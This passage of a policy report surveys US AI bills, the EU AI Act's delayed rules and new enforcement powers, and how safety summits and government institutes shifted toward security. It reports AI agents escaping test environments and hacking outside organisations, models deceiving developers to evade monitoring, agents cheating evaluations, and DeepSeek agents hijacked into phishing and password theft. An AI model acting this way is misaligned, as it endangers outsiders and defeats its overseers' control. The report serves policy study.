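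Bullock calls this effectively a licensing regime, with no fair procedure for the company. The episode also shows that national security arguments can support strong state powers as easily as deregulation. But the worry about Fable 5 was more about what the model could do than about whether China might overtake the United States. The link to rivalry is clearer in a House proposal. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how it would have the federal AI centre assess competitors' systems as well as American ones.

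### The House draft of June 2026

That proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan had long wanted more oversight of AI and wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos. Both still promised American leadership. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte says the draft "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan says it would position the country to set the global standard.

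The draft's heaviest duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. Unlike China's registration rules, the draft also covers risks from models a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

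Outside auditors licensed by CAISI would check each large developer within a year of the law taking effect and every six months after that. They would judge both whether the developer had followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI would receive $100 million a year.

Bullock thinks a national law could do most for safety here. Illinois also requires audits, but its law has no licensing system. Companies there choose and pay their auditors, so auditors would have reason to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for safety plans. California can do little about a company that publishes a vague plan, and Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

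The draft is weaker than state law in other respects. A developer would have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a serious incident omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. State laws include these cases, which bear most directly on loss of control. Bullock adds that an auditor might find a company's precautions inadequate without anyone having clear power to make the company improve them.

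In exchange for these duties, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI after its release. Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the national version.

Safety groups objected mainly to this part. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

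Which state laws the draft would preempt depends on what counts as regulating AI development. Bullock expects judges to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules. By the same reasoning, a state could not require chatbots to behave in a way that companies could achieve only by changing how they train them. The draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and it might override several states' child safety rules for chatbots.

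Bullock is more worried about the draft blocking future state laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and a three-year ban would cover a period in which models are likely to become far more dangerous. Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless its preemption is narrowed. If it displaced only the three frontier laws, most of the safety groups opposing it would probably support it or stay neutral. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports opposition from industry and labour.

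### Competing bills in late 2026

On 23 July, Obernolte and colleagues, including Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill focused on the safety duties. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and set uniform national standards to keep rules from varying by state. Obernolte again said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

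The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would legally require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz, who had argued for light regulation in 2025, now said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators still disagreed about who should test the models.

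Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

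In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher legislation, including outside testing and government power to stop risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The charge is somewhat convincing against a company that drafts its own law, but less so against audits required only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also does not show whether a given rule would prevent harm.

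| Proposal | Main effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ban most state AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 |
| Defence bill provision, 2025 | Block state AI laws | Republicans dropped it |
| Great American AI Act | Require audits and override state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports under national standards | Introduced in July 2026, with no floor vote by 17 September |
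| Senate bill | Create a duty of care and a power to block models, and override state laws | No published text by 14 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's bill | Give the government a narrow power to block models and override some state laws | Published by Politico in October 2026, with changes promised |

In late September, News From The States wrote in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections. The Democrats then won both chambers and take control in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

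### How much the argument decided

Trump's AI orders and Action Plan fit a dispute over political bias better than a race with China. The only state law that the December 2025 order singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might make models give false answers. The Action Plan's changes to the federal risk guide concern misinformation, diversity and climate change. Neither the Colorado law nor the guidance on those topics does much to delay the training of a frontier model, and we would expect policies driven by fear of losing to China to concentrate on rules that slow frontier developers.

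Industry pressure is another explanation. TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025) notes that technology companies had lobbied for limits on the states' power. These companies would prefer one light set of rules whether or not China was catching up. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, planned to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. But the moratorium failed despite both the lobbying and the race argument. Senators from both parties put the states' right to legislate first, even though the United States was competing with China just as hard at the time.

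Doubts about the danger mattered too. The Action Plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which is easier to believe if the risks seem distant. Between the Senate vote and the House draft, the evidence of danger changed much more than the rivalry did. Mythos therefore better explains the new interest in audits and testing than China does, and it is the reason Trahan gave. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the 2026 draft also offered better terms, overriding fewer state laws for a shorter time and adding safety duties in return.

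The race argument most clearly influences what politicians feel they must promise. Even the sponsors of compulsory audits presented them as a way to keep America ahead, and every national bill they considered came with limits on the states. A president can use the argument to remove a safety duty without waiting for Congress, but a lasting new duty on companies usually needs a law. Rivalry can therefore weaken federal safety rules faster than a shared fear of AI can restore them.

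It is harder to tell whether the argument persuades voters. A survey experiment could test this by asking two randomly chosen groups about the same safety rule and mentioning China to only one of them. The midterm results are weak evidence because AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign.

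## The European Union's AI law under competitive and American pressure

Unlike the United States, the EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, with binding duties and fines. The duties apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most demanding ones, and in August it began enforcing others against the companies that build frontier models. The postponement came during a trade dispute in which President Trump threatened tariffs over European treatment of American technology companies. American pressure is only one of several possible causes of the postponement, and the EU did not delay the rules closest to frontier safety, so this is not a simple case of rivalry weakening safety.

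### Duties for uses and duties for models

One part of the Act regulates what people use AI for. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* explains that a system can count as high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and the courts, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it is used in employment. Its provider must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it and keep monitoring it after release.

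The other part regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the Act, the most advanced models may pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control. China's registration test leaves out most of these risks.

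Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law's duties for AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Delaying the high-risk duties therefore mostly affects people whom a biased hiring program or a faulty device might harm, and has little effect on whether a developer can control its most capable model.

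### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changing the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the first version would have applied the rules for listed areas six months after the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, and the rules for products a year after that decision. Without a decision, the rules would have applied at the end of 2027 and in August 2028, respectively.

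The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, provisionally agreed on fixed dates on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) approved the text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms those dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

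| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

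Some systems will remain exempt from the high-risk duties long after the dates in the table. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Selling one unit before the start date is enough to exempt later copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so the exemption matters more for private employers than for the police.

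The new bans cover apps made for "nudifying" photographs, and also general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X after sexualised images made with its Grok tool spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

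The European Union's regulation also loosens the Act in other ways. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so software that only assists users or improves performance does not count as one. It also exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act and requires the Commission to add corresponding rules to machinery law by August 2028.

When the Commission announced the proposal, one of its officials said that "simplification is not deregulation", according to To Vima's *EU Delays 'High Risk' AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*, which draws on Reuters. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus did weaken at least one duty already in force, although an independent guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that the EU rolled back none. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff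 understood AI, and now they need only support staff in learning about it.

The official's statement fairly describes the high-risk requirements that will eventually apply, since most of them survive. It is less fair about the time before then. A job applicant rejected by a biased program in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

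The best-documented cause of the delay is the lack of technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to meet a legal requirement. The regulation attributes the new dates to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had raised both problems before it proposed the delay. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, opposed a delay but stressed that the standards and authorities had to be ready. The movable dates in the first proposal also fit this explanation, because they would have brought the rules into force soon after the standards were ready.

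Late standards cannot explain everything in the Omnibus, however. They gave the EU no reason to weaken the duty on staff training, for example.

Europe's fear of falling behind explains more of these changes. On 8 October 2025, six weeks before the proposal, Virkkunen presented a plan to make the EU "a true AI Continent" and its businesses more competitive around the world (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The final regulation also mentions competitiveness when it explains why companies need help with overlapping rules. CADE reports that the Commission estimated its wider digital package could save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The rivalry here is over markets, since Virkkunen's plan was to spread AI through European industry, not to reach superintelligence first.

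Evidence also points to industry lobbying. To Vima reports that the delay followed pushback from major technology companies, and compares it to the EU's earlier retreat on environmental rules after complaints from business. According to the regulation, stakeholders' experience led to the weaker training duty. But the changes benefit many small and medium-sized European companies, which get simpler procedures, as well as American technology giants. Business also did not get everything it might have wanted, since the May deal restored providers' duty to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

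The evidence for American pressure is mostly timing. In August 2025 the Commission rejected Trump's claim that its digital rules discriminated against American companies (PYMNTS, *EU Rejects Trump's Claims of Bias in Digital Services Rules*, 2025). On 5 September, eleven weeks before the Omnibus proposal, Trump threatened a trade investigation over a $3.5 billion fine on Google (The Washington Times, 2025). But the fine concerned online advertising, and Virkkunen was still defending the AI Act's original timetable 18 days after the threat.

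In another threat in December, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on European services and named Mistral AI among the companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The threat came too late to have caused the proposal, but it could have influenced the negotiations that followed.

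The EU's choice of which duties to delay also suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The leading frontier developers are American, so if the EU had mainly wanted to placate Washington, it would have had most reason to postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It kept those on schedule and postponed rules that also burden European employers and manufacturers. The American threats may still have helped people who wanted a delay for other reasons.

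### The trade dispute in 2026

American complaints in 2026 centred on two other laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest technology platforms treat their competitors, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal and harmful content online. In April the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report by the American think tank ITIF, quotes this remark and sets out how the United States could respond if the talks failed. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

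*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that members of Congress had asked for a Section 301 investigation of both laws. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (USTR, 2026), Greer called the fine part of an "increasingly aggressive approach targeting U.S. technology firms".

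Trump announced an investigation the next day. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, promised that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff. The EU published the Omnibus on the same day, but lawmakers had already settled its text.

In November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital regulation, so counting them as retaliation for the AI Act would exaggerate how far the dispute over technology rules had gone.

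### New powers over frontier models

The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. While the Omnibus was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay to the high-risk rules would not directly affect the Commission's power to enforce these duties. That power took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

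The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now:

- demand information, and access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require a provider to reduce a model's risks;
- restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

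The Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions, and uses its formal powers when discussions are not enough. But providers can no longer simply refuse to cooperate. In June, after questions about Anthropic's Mythos model, Virkkunen said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

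The Omnibus postponed duties for employers and manufacturers, but it also tightened supervision of the largest AI companies by giving the AI Office more power over products built on these models. When the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the product, the AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises the product, with some exceptions. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

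The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that such a small office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models.

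SaferAI and other groups had just urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the Act was enforced for years. If the Commission avoided fines for fear of tariffs, American pressure could weaken the Act without changing its text.

### The first cases and the research exemption

The EU soon had its first cases. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests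 to advanced developers covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor model use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

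The two companies may have a strong legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over them. Bloomberg's sources described a different view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act gives the Commission's position some support. A provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so at least one duty begins before release. But that duty does not necessarily bring every experiment under the Act, and researchers would have little certainty if an exemption ended whenever an experiment went wrong.

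If the lawyers are right, the EU has a gap much like the one in China's registration rules, which exempt models that companies use only internally. The EU could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from sale but might have no power over tests in which the same model attacked outsiders. The draft Great American AI Act would explicitly cover internal models. If the Commission is right, companies that want to sell in Europe may have to follow European rules on how they contain models in American laboratories. Washington might well object, since Trump criticized state AI laws that reach beyond the state's borders in his December 2025 order.

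The Commission had not opened the investigations by 6 December, so it is not yet clear how the American government will respond to them. Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests that a large penalty could bring another tariff threat. But the White House would find it harder to dismiss an AI safety fine as protectionism. One of the victims, Hugging Face, is an American platform, and Soares reports that US lawmakers have proposed a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down models that pose severe risks.

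## How summits and government institutes moved from safety to security

No international body has the kind of powers over frontier models that the EU began using in August 2026. Governments that wanted to cooperate on AI safety have relied on voluntary declarations at a series of summits, and on public institutes that test models with the developers' consent. Most of these summits and institutes began in 2023 and 2024 with "safety" in their names, and many had dropped the word by 2026. Later summits also focused much less on catastrophic risk. The institutes kept testing for dangerous abilities because even governments impatient with talk of safety wanted to know whether a model could break into computer networks.

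### What the summits promised

The first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed on an unusually frank account of the dangers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions problems in controlling AI systems. The participants promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to them, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but they set no limits on what anyone could build.

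China had a smaller part in this than the list of names suggests. It helped to identify the dangers, but it was not among the ten countries that backed a separate statement on testing for them the next day. The EU and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also backed that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help build chemical weapons or evade human oversight. The United States signed and China did not, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments. Ten governments and the EU also agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network.

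The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, while 61 countries and blocs signed it, China Focus reports. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the signatories included China, India and France, and the declaration called for safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) adds that the staff of the American safety institute had not been invited. Vance also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and cautioned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. His speech is the closest thing to an official American explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. Britain said the declaration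 lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Unlike Vance, it was partly objecting that the text took too little account of danger.

A year later, both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The declaration does not contain the word "safety" or mention catastrophe or loss of control. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" favours voluntary, industry-led measures, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text. The Bletchley Declaration uses "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity".

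| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Study frontier risks together and develop policies for them |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed | Make AI safe, ethical, open and inclusive |
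| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 on the published list | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and secure AI |

The New Delhi list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total of 91 countries and organisations. Governments can more easily agree on a text that requires so little of them, so the long list does not show that they had become more willing to restrain AI.

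Rivalry explains only part of this change. New Delhi was the first of the summits held in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the Indian hosts wanted to discuss what AI could do for economic growth and social inclusion. Countries without frontier developers have good reasons to care more about affordable access than about how foreign companies test their models. But American policy made it harder to put frontier safety back into the text, because the United States had already rejected a declaration with much milder language than Bletchley's.

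### The British institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute shortly before the Bletchley summit. The government told the UK Parliament that the institute's job was to build the state's ability to test AI systems and research their safety. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

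Most of the dropped work therefore concerned social harms rather than catastrophes. In July 2025, five months after the change, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is central to preventing loss of control and has no obvious connection with ordinary crime.

The institute's tests of hacking ability also continued. In July 2026 it worked with its American counterpart on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline it had set for publishing the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American centre.)

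In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. In the other test, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser and tried to turn them into working attacks. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

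The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately built-in route for the attacker, so one success in ten does not mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. But the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

These evaluations measure misuse risk as directly as anything the institute did under its old name. They are also the kind of safety work most likely to continue after such a change, because a security agency would want them anyway. The alignment fund is better evidence that the British government still cared about dangers that don't involve a human attacker.

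### The American centre

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that would have kept "safety" in the US institute's name and left its responsibilities largely the same. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

By October 2026 the centre's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the government to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026). The State Department applied the term even to job titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman,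 2026). The centre's name therefore does not mean that it studies only systems far more capable than people.

Lutnick promised that the centre would check models but that "we're not going to regulate it", a remark quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This was less of a change than it sounds, because the original institute had also depended on voluntary cooperation. The remit changed more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these tasks, among others:

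- test models for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments";
- ensure American dominance of international standards.

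The last two tasks concern trade, and the fourth could bring the centre into conflict with the EU's AI Office, which also tests frontier models. Loss of control is not among the examples of demonstrable risks, but the centre has done related work, including research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Its publications listed on the NIST website also include guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, a subject that became urgent after agents escaped from test environments in 2026.

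The institute survived, despite early predictions that it would disappear. Fortune (2025) described it as effectively finished in February 2025, when the administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often supplied models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could assess their full capabilities.

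Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the agreements a sharp change from a policy of beating China through fast innovation without guardrails. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, had already described the 2025 renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The evaluations support that view, but the centre's budget and leadership do not suggest that the mission was a priority.

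Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June to write the centre into law with $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's current budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

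The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The first, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in April. The second resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre.

### Testing without publication

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's new order on voluntary testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the centre was expected to keep testing internally. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy has some justification, because detailed reports on what models can do may help an attacker choose which one to use.

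But the government also withheld the rules of the testing programme, a voluntary framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether anything happens if it fails.

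In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had ordered the pause in publication. A White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that critics feared political interference with test results, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

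According to NIST's list, the centre released assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) after the June instruction, so ABC News overstates the change when it reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The list includes no assessments of American models from that period. As a result, the public learned much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

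### How tests of Chinese models serve the rivalry

Trump's AI Action Plan required the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The centre published its first results, on DeepSeek, in September 2025, after comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model.

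To test safety, testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working on, an attack known as agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which phrases requests to get around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

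The hijacking results matter to anyone who builds a product on DeepSeek, in any country. But Lutnick used the safety evaluation to promote American AI in the competition for markets, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreaking results support a warning about the models tested, but not about other foreign AI, such as a French model. The performance results have little to do with safety.

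The centre's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda because some of their findings were awkward for the United States. In 2025, the centre found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found the new DeepSeek model cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) said the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. NIST (2026) adds that it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

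The V4 report also put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To estimate this, the centre treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The centre estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It assumed that a model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. DeepSeek V4 came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 looked about as good as models that were only two months old.

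Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, but the eight-month figure applies only to that mix of tasks.

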